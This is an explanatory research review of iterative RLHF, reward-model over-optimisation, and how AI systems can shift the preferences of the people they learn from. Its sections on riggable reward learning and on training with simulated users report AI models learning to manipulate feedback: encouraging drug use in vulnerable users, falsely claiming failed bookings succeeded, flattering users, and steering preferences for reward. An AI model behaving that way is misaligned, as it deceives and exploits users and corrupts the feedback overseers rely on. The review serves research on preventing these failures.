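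Pooling comparisons from all rounds did best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This is probably because it used more data, since by the fourth round a pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Sampling equally from each round, with the total kept at 1,000, did only slightly better than using the latest round alone, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its variety.

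Some of the early improvement in the main result may have come from finally having enough comparisons rather than from seeing the policy's new answers. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned very little from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, and the first round here had only 1,000. The models and data differ, so the threshold may not carry over. A single round with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers would separate the two explanations.

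*Combining reward models.* When each reward model had 70 million parameters, combining models from different rounds gave no clear advantage over using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest of the models' scores improved the results considerably, and both methods came close to pooling by the fourth round. A developer who cannot keep old comparisons, perhaps for privacy reasons, might therefore keep old reward models instead, if they are large enough.

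When each round continued training the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from early mistakes. It over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had also made its outputs less varied, which left fewer alternatives to reinforce in later rounds. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

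Restarting throws away what the policy has learned, so each round can go only as far as one training run allows. *RLoop* (2025) describes a compromise for long reinforcement learning of language models. Each phase starts by briefly training the original model on a small set of high-quality outputs, so some progress carries over through the data. In that study, ordinary training collapsed after about 750 steps, while training with restarts stayed stable.

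Carrying a policy over can work, as it did for Ackermann and colleagues, whose policies kept improving. They used a KL penalty constant of 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, though the scores may not be on the same scale. Restarting probably matters most when a weak penalty has already let the policy move too far from its starting point. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, neither approach produced the equal gains in every round that the formula from Gao and colleagues predicts. The formula assumes that distance accumulates across rounds, which does not happen when policies are restarted, and the carried-over policies stopped improving.

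### Alignment collapse

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can reinforce errors instead of removing them. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and these answers become the next training data. Retraining may correct these ratings, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. If this continues, the policy ends up far from what people want, an outcome Gauthier et al. call *alignment collapse*.

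They trace the problem to a missing term in the policy's gradient. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's parameters after it has trained on the policy's answers, and $J$ the average score minus the KL penalty. The full effect of a change in the policy is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

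Ordinary training uses only $\partial J/\partial\theta$, which treats the reward model as fixed. The product after it, called the *parameter-steering* term, measures how the policy's answers alter the reward model that will score it next. An overrated answer will lose some of its score once the reward model trains on it, so including this term would weaken the policy's incentive to give that answer.

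The full term is too expensive to compute for large models. Their method, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), uses an approximation that replaces the score $r(y)$ with

$$r(y)-c\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2,$$

where $U(y)$ is the true score, $c$ sets the strength of the correction, and the squared gradient measures how much training on the answer would change its score. Suppose one answer scores 3 but is worth 1, and another scores 2 and is worth 2. If $c$ times the squared gradient is 0.6 for both, the overrated answer drops to 1.8 and the accurate one stays at 2, so the policy now prefers the better answer.

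This approximation may be safer than the exact term. The exact term favours any answer that leads to higher scores from the retrained reward model, which could include answers that cause it to overrate other answers. FPO counts only an answer's effect on its own score, so it always penalises overrating. Foresight alone would not guarantee that a policy serves people better, because it would still be maximising the reward model's score rather than the true one.

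In the main toy experiment, the policy produces ten numbers instead of text. The true score peaks at 10 when the first two numbers are 2.5 and the rest are zero. The reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, and in each of 4,000 rounds it trains on the 50 most recent outputs. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. With FPO, it reached the peak. However, FPO had an advantage in this comparison because its correction used the true score directly.

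Gauthier and colleagues also prove, for a simpler reward model that multiplies each number by a weight, that ordinary retraining can settle on a poor result. In a version with two numbers, the true score peaks at 10 for the output (2, 2), and the reward model starts with weight only on the first number. The policy always produces a single output in the direction of the weights, so training on that output can change the size of the weights but not their direction. With the constants from their simulation, and ignoring a small term that shrinks the weights, the process settles at about (3.2, 0), which has a true score of 2.0, a fifth of the best possible score. The reward model also gives this output a score of 2.0, so it has no error on the only output it is trained on.

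They then tested FPO on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a frozen copy of the same model in place of people. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest score, with or without the correction. One version of FPO had access to the true preferences, while the other estimated the reward model's error from its latest update, assuming that an answer whose score had just fallen was probably overrated. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

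| Version of FPO, against ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Without access | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

The result without access is the one that matters in practice, and it is weak, with a win rate of 52.5% if ties count as half a win. A difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and each method was trained only once. The estimated corrections had the right sign 93% of the time, so they may have been the wrong size.

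The final test also compared answers on truthfulness, whereas the preferences used in training came from a stand-in for people that favored answers it found more probable. FPO's lead therefore shows that it gave better answers on TruthfulQA, but not that it prevented a collapse in the true score. The version with access to the true preferences also gave some unhelpful answers. When asked to complete the name of the Gulf state called "the United what?", it replied that it had no information.

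### Whether the findings conflict

Wolf and colleagues saw errors shrink over the rounds, while Gauthier and colleagues saw a policy drift away from the best output. Differences between the experiments explain most of this:

| | Wolf and colleagues, best method | Gauthier and colleagues, ordinary training in the toy experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 long ones | 4,000 short ones |
| Judgments kept | All | Latest 50 |
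| Policy | Restarts each round | Carries over |
| Reward model | Starts afresh each round | Carries over |
| Outcome | Over-optimisation shrank | Policy drifted from the peak |

Gauthier and colleagues tested two of these conditions. When the reward model kept training on every past output, ordinary training came close to the peak. Keeping the latest 500 outputs instead of 50 did not reliably help, but at five new outputs a round, 500 outputs cover only 100 of the 4,000 rounds. A larger reward model, with layers of 256 units instead of 32, also largely prevented the collapse, even though it still trained on only the latest 50 outputs.

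The papers' results therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that keeping all the data helps, and when Wolf and colleagues carried the policy over without pooling the data, it failed in their experiments too. In the tests that avoided collapse, the policy updates still left out the gradient term for the policy's effect on the reward model, so this omission cannot cause collapse by itself. It seems to do harm mainly when the reward model has too little capacity or data to score both old and new answers accurately. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' argument that over-optimisation comes from misspecification combined with a shift in the answers.

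Policies that restarted still improved with reward models of 70 million parameters, a hundredth of the size of the model that stood in for people, so a small reward model is not enough to cause collapse either. But four rounds may be too few for a slow drift to appear, and neither paper tests a language model over thousands of rounds while measuring the true score throughout.

The length example shows why pooling helps. With the weak penalty, the policy alternated between 2 and 10 sentences because each reward model captured only the latest slope. If the reward model fits one line to the comparisons from all rounds, the policy writes 10 sentences after the first round, then 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9. It approaches 6, the best compromise between the user's preference and the penalty, even though the reward model can still fit only a straight line.

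Pooling has a drawback that these experiments could not reveal, because their true preferences never changed. When a user changes their mind, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons adapts slowly, but discounting the old comparisons would remove its only evidence about answers that the policy no longer gives. A developer could instead show the user some of the old pairs again and replace the old judgments with new ones. This would keep the evidence about those answers and update it to match the user's current preferences, but the user would have to spend time judging answers that the policy no longer gives.

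## When the system changes the people it learns from

In those experiments, the answers could not change the simulated raters' preferences, but real people's preferences can change in response to the answers they get. Suppose an assistant estimates that a user favours brief answers by 1.10 points, when the user actually slightly prefers detail. The assistant gives only brief answers for a year, the user loses patience with long ones, and the true gap becomes 1.10. The tracking error falls to zero because the user's preference has changed to match the assistant's original estimate.

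A learner that trains on its own estimate of people's preferences can get a higher score without serving people any better. It can change the feedback, for instance by hiding a mistake from the user, or change people so that they come to approve of what it already does. This can happen without any plan, because if misleading answers win more approval, training makes them more likely, whatever the reason for the approval.

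### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. They describe the learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the expected outcome of learning,

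$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the history onwards. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions can only reveal a fact that the world has already fixed. Formally, some rule $P(R\mid\mu)$ links reward functions to possible environments $\mu$, and

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the agent's actions affect the outcome only by providing evidence about $\mu$. The agent cannot shift a belief in a chosen direction, on average, by choosing which evidence to gather.

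In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor reward function pays 1, so the child scores more if the answer is "banker". Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say:

| Parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
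|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree, either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent, either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother also lowers the reward by one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 point from asking the father, even though asking her is the worse action under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process does after some relabelling of its reward functions.

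When the parents' answers are independent, the child cannot raise the chance of hearing "banker", but can still affect the result. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the right career existed beforehand. An agent can exploit this kind of influence, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it earns its reward when its own side loses. Each goal still has a 50% chance, which makes the process unriggable, but the agent benefits from the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, warns that even a process of the form "have a prior, update it based on evidence" can allow manipulation.

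If the set of possible environments is large enough, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable process that has the same expected reward function as any given unriggable one, and so the same best behaviour. The constructed reward functions can be strange. In the example where the parents answer independently, the reward function is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function if both say "banker", and half of each function if they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in either situation, and the average of the two reward functions is the banker function.

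They also ran the example as a small grid game. The agent can walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and loses 0.1 points per step. They compared a standard agent with a *counterfactual* one, whose reward function is whatever the mother would have said under a fixed default policy of walking to her.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
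|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first two rows, the agent can predict both parents' answers with certainty. In the first row, it still walks to the mother because its rule counts only answers it has received. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would lower its score. The counterfactual agent does better partly because the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct, and someone has to make that choice in any real application.

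The paper concludes that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This conflicts with the main reason for collecting ongoing feedback, which is that designers expect to make mistakes and want to correct them later. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

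### Preferences that respond to the system

An uninfluenceable process needs a fixed fact to learn. If the system's own actions change what a person wants, it is unclear which fact that should be. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build a decision model for this case. Alongside the state of the world $s$, it has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's action $a$ affects both states:

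$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores exposure at −100, while the converted Bob scores it at 100. If doing nothing scores zero, the best policy over three steps depends on which Bob does the scoring:

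| Whose preferences count | Three exposures | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | $-100+100+100=100$ | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | $100+100+100=300$ | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | $-100-100-100=-300$ | 0 |

Scoring by Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people would want here. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues take another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he has become a poet. So scoring by initial preferences can still reward the system for changing someone, even into a person who rejects those preferences.

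The paper compares eight definitions of alignment:

| Definition | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The score of each action by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards changing people so that later actions score higher |
| Final reward | The score of every action by the person's preferences at the end | Ignores any objection the person had before changing |
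| Initial reward | The score of every action by the person's preferences at the start | Locks in old preferences and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts | The score by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would without the system | Rules out useful influence and often leaves only inaction |
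| Myopic reward | The score of the next action alone | Reduces capability and still permits influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | The score by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to choose that set, and can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Often leaves only inaction |

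ParetoUD allows influence that every version of the person would accept. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because the original Bob objects to exposure.

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. A system that considers only the next step will not convert Bob, because his first reaction is −100, but it will choose clickbait, which gains attention now and loses trust later. A system that plans further ahead can account for that lost trust, but also for the reward that converting Bob brings from the third step.

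Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time definition. Ordinary RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. These comparisons are simplified, but they help explain why people can prefer flattering answers.

The same numbers could also describe a daily run that Bob dreads at first and comes to enjoy, which many people would want an assistant to encourage. The two cases differ in how the change came about, which the model does not represent. Keswani and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to separate legitimate from arbitrary changes in people's judgments about kidney patients. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

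### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training does when some users reward harmful answers. Language models played the users. In each round, a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to them, they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the model trained on the results. The researchers used four settings:

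- Users asked for support with a harmful urge, such as drug use, and some of them rewarded encouragement.
- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing the error.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

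In the first setting, the researchers then made only some of the users vulnerable. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To see why so few are enough, suppose a vulnerable user gives harmful encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice scores $0.98-0.02=0.96$ on average, and encouraging everyone scores −0.96. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else good advice scores 1.00. The extra 0.04 rewards targeting, but a developer would hardly notice it in an average.

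The safeguards had limited success. Mixing in data from standard safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Another method used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained models scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved scores on these tests but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

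Because the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users, the experiment shows that a model can learn to find vulnerable users, but not how many exist. The researchers call the third setting unrealistic. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns, and the users did not carry changed preferences into later rounds. The results are therefore evidence that a model can learn to exploit feedback, but not evidence of lasting changes in what people want. The GPT-4o update suggests that models can also learn to exploit feedback from real users.

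### Trials with real people

Several randomised trials have measured how AI changes real people over weeks. In the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the UK talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or politics. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation with an AI and were surveyed again a month later.

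The trial mainly tested whether *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, and *wanting*, the desire to continue it, diverge. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over half of this narrowing came from rising ratings of the cold versions. The rest came from ratings of the warm versions, which fell by about 0.17 points per session, or 3 points in total. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

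Signs of wanting moved the other way. People with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month for everyone, and faster with warmer versions, though mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Those with a warm version also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. Attachment and appeal both peaked with a moderately warm version, and typical models released in 2025 are already fairly close to that level of warmth.

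On average, then, liking and wanting diverge, but modestly. The evidence about individuals is harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, and they treat this as a signal of dependency. But 41.1% of participants liked it less and 68.2% wanted it more, so 28% would fall into both groups if the two trends were unrelated. The randomised comparison is better evidence. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional subjects. Both figures compare versions of the AI with each other, not with using no AI.

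Using a warm version for a month had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A developer who relied on comparisons from the first session would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured a change in preferences more directly. They asked 981 people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, before and after 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. People could choose both an AI and a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on the subject of the conversations, which the researchers had assigned at random:

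| Assigned subject | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The trial had no group without AI, as Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, their earlier report on the same participants. Outside events could therefore explain part of the overall change, but not the differences between subjects.

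In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. Part of this change looks like ordinary learning, because people found the AI more supportive than they had expected. A system that treated every such change as manipulation would ignore what people learned from talking to the AI.

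Flattery also has effects that last beyond one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People still preferred close friends and family to their AI as a source of advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, so the trial does not show that it keeps growing. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm.

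When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it mainly because they felt understood, and were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The wording of the question can change such choices. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people favoured a standard model's answers over those of a model retrained by DPO when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose the retrained model more often, though not clearly more than half the time.

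Other evidence gives reason to doubt that AI companions are uniquely addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of the companion app Replika or word games, and followed up four weeks later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial matching this description, with 183 people, in which the word games proved more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with lower well-being among Character.AI users over about a year. But it did not assign people at random, and only 37% of the original participants returned, so it cannot show that companionship caused the lower well-being.

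The trials by Kirk, Shi and Ibrahim and their colleagues show that an AI can change what real people want, but they do not report retraining the AI on participants' ratings. Williams and colleagues show that an AI can learn during training to exploit feedback from simulated people. None of these studies observed a model changing real users and then learning from their changed feedback.

### Three defences

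A developer can learn from people whom the system has not influenced. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with instructions in an envelope. An agent that must follow whatever someone writes in the envelope an hour from now can write the instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead follow what someone *would have written* if nobody had switched it on. The developer cannot observe what would have happened and has to estimate it, probably from people who do not use the system. Those people lack the users' experience, and they may become scarce, since a third of the participants in Kirk's trial had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Using paid annotators offers partial protection. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it cannot target that person's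 weaknesses, though it can still exploit those that most annotators share.

Another defence is to use people's earlier preferences as a fixed standard. Besides the problem of Derek the poet, this can stop people from improving. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward model from a client who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and then keeps encouraging that thinking even after he might have begun to question it. Updating the standard from time to time may not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. Earlier preferences are also not always better informed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's first ratings overstated the appeal of a warm AI the most.

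A third defence penalises the system for changing people. Training could maximise

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\text{score}]-c\,D\big(P(\theta\mid\pi),\,P(\theta\mid\text{no system})\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far people's preferences move from where they would have gone without the system, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The right strength depends on how far ahead the system looks. With real-time scoring, a one-off penalty of 300 points outweighs the 100 points from converting Bob over three steps, but not the 800 points available over ten. A penalty large enough to rule out every change would also stop a tutor or a therapist from doing their job, because $D$ treats good and bad changes alike.

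The penalty also requires an estimate of how preferences would have developed without the system. A randomly chosen group without access, like the one in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, can provide this estimate for a population but not for each user. If a system changed only 2% of its users, by two points each on a seven-point scale, the average would move by 0.04 points. Their trial only just detected a difference of 0.37 points, so detecting 0.04 would take more than 80 times as many people.

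## Retraining in rounds with real people, and judging whether it has settled

Several companies have repeatedly retrained a model on judgments from real people. Their results, like those from simulated rounds, show that fresh judgments usually improve the next version. They provide much less evidence on whether the process ever settles, because few teams tested for it.

### Early rounds

The first well-known test of ongoing feedback used a program instead of people to give the feedback. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on comparisons collected throughout training and others on comparisons from the start only. The agents with only early feedback did poorly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Their reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play, so it captured only part of the real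 reward.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested retraining in rounds with real people. About once a week, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to newly trained models, added their comparisons to the existing ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained only on older data, though the new assistant had also trained on about 20% more data, with better settings.

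The researchers therefore ran a fairer test, on helpfulness only. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from the same number, but two thirds of them compared answers from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. They trained each policy only once, but the result suggests that fresh comparisons help because of the answers they cover, not just because they add data.

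The final reward model was less accurate on newer, better answers. It predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy on the earliest answers, 70% on the next set and 67% on the newest. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so raters also disagree more, which lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach. A developer who saw only the falling accuracy might conclude that training had gone wrong.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process at Meta, which collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of a chatbot. The reward models' accuracy was still rising with more data when the work ended, so Meta stopped at the fifth version before learning had levelled off. The third version, which learned only from the second version's best answers, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team noticed this by reading the model's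 output, while overall results kept improving. It then included the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

### CharacterFlywheel

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a longer series. Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025. The stated goal was to increase engagement. After launch, each round worked roughly as follows:

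1. The team sampled recent conversations, removed private or unsafe material, and limited any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two answers. They also marked unnecessary refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote some poor answers.
3. A reward model learned from these choices. Separate models learned to predict what users would do, such as give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes.
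4. For each sampled conversation, a model wrote several answers, and the highest-scoring one became a training example if its score was high enough.
5. A new version learned to imitate these examples, received small corrections through DPO, and then trained by reinforcement learning on the annotators' reward model.

Training therefore relied mostly on the annotators' preferences. The team tried five user signals and kept two, the thumbs-up and the quick reply, but used them only to help rank answers in step 4, because reinforcement learning would have exploited the signals' flaws. Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and often give one to the full answer that follows, so a model that predicts thumbs-up favours long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, which rewards flattery. Nie and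 colleagues compare this effect to the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

The team tested each release for seven days. Typically, a random 10% of traffic went to the new version and another 10% to the current one. The tests measured two things:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar Y_i,\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i>0},$$

where $\bar Y_i$ is the share of periods in the week in which user $i$ engaged at all, and $S_i$ is the user's total engagement. Breadth rises when people come back more often, and depth rises when those who use the product use it more. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The paper gives these figures for three of them:

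| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

On conversations from users, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time. This was the highest rate yet, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable, which is over-optimisation in a live product. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12.

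The team then decided that a new version's win rate according to the reward model should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also treated a large gap between the user and internal figures as a warning. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.62 points, so the limit restricts how far the score can rise in one round. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix after version 12, and one failure is too little evidence to show that 65% is the right limit.

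A separate test gives better evidence that fresh data matter. The team trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### What the engagement figures leave open

Neither breadth nor depth measures why people came back. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's desire to continue with a warm AI grew while their enjoyment of it declined, and a change like that could raise both measures. The annotators do not correct for this, because they also chose the more engaging answer. The series shows that a company can learn what keeps people talking, which may differ from what those people value or would endorse on reflection.

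Some of the gains also had little to do with learning preferences. Generating images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. Version 10, which could also send images unprompted, added another 2.1% along with other improvements. Version 7 was worse at difficult mathematics than the Llama model it came from, scoring 50.5% on a test before launch compared with 68.0% for the Llama model.

Because each test compared a version only with the one before, the measured gains may not accumulate. Suppose users enjoy any change, and each new version raises engagement by 3% for a month before the novelty wears off. Every version would then beat the previous one in its seven-day test, but the fifteenth would be no better than the eighth. Total engagement did rise over the period, but Nie and colleagues say that model updates were not the only cause. The tests could also miss a slow decline. If each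 version flattered users slightly more than the last, no test would show the full increase, because none would compare the first version with the last.

### Which stage of training sets the values

A model can go through many rounds of preference training without much change in the opinions it expresses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then through preference training. The preference training used one of three methods: PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model; DPO; or SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

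At many points in training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers defined a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities, and its drift as the change in that average:

$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(T)_s-v_t(T)_s,$$

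where $T$ is the topic, $s$ is one of the three stances, and $t$ and $t'$ are the start and end of a training stage.

Fine-tuning changed the models quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, its answers shifted 15 points towards support. Both shifts match the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

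Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on popular data sets then changes these values little or not at all. Their own figures for one such data set are more mixed. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

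A change of 27 points is not minimal, and it is larger than the 15-point change from fine-tuning on Alpaca. The low figures for DPO are also misleading, because DPO made neutral answers 10 to 13 points less likely and mostly replaced them with opposing ones on immigration and climate change. The evidence supports the weaker claim that fine-tuning sets the starting point and ordinary preference data move the model from there by an amount that depends on the topic and the method.

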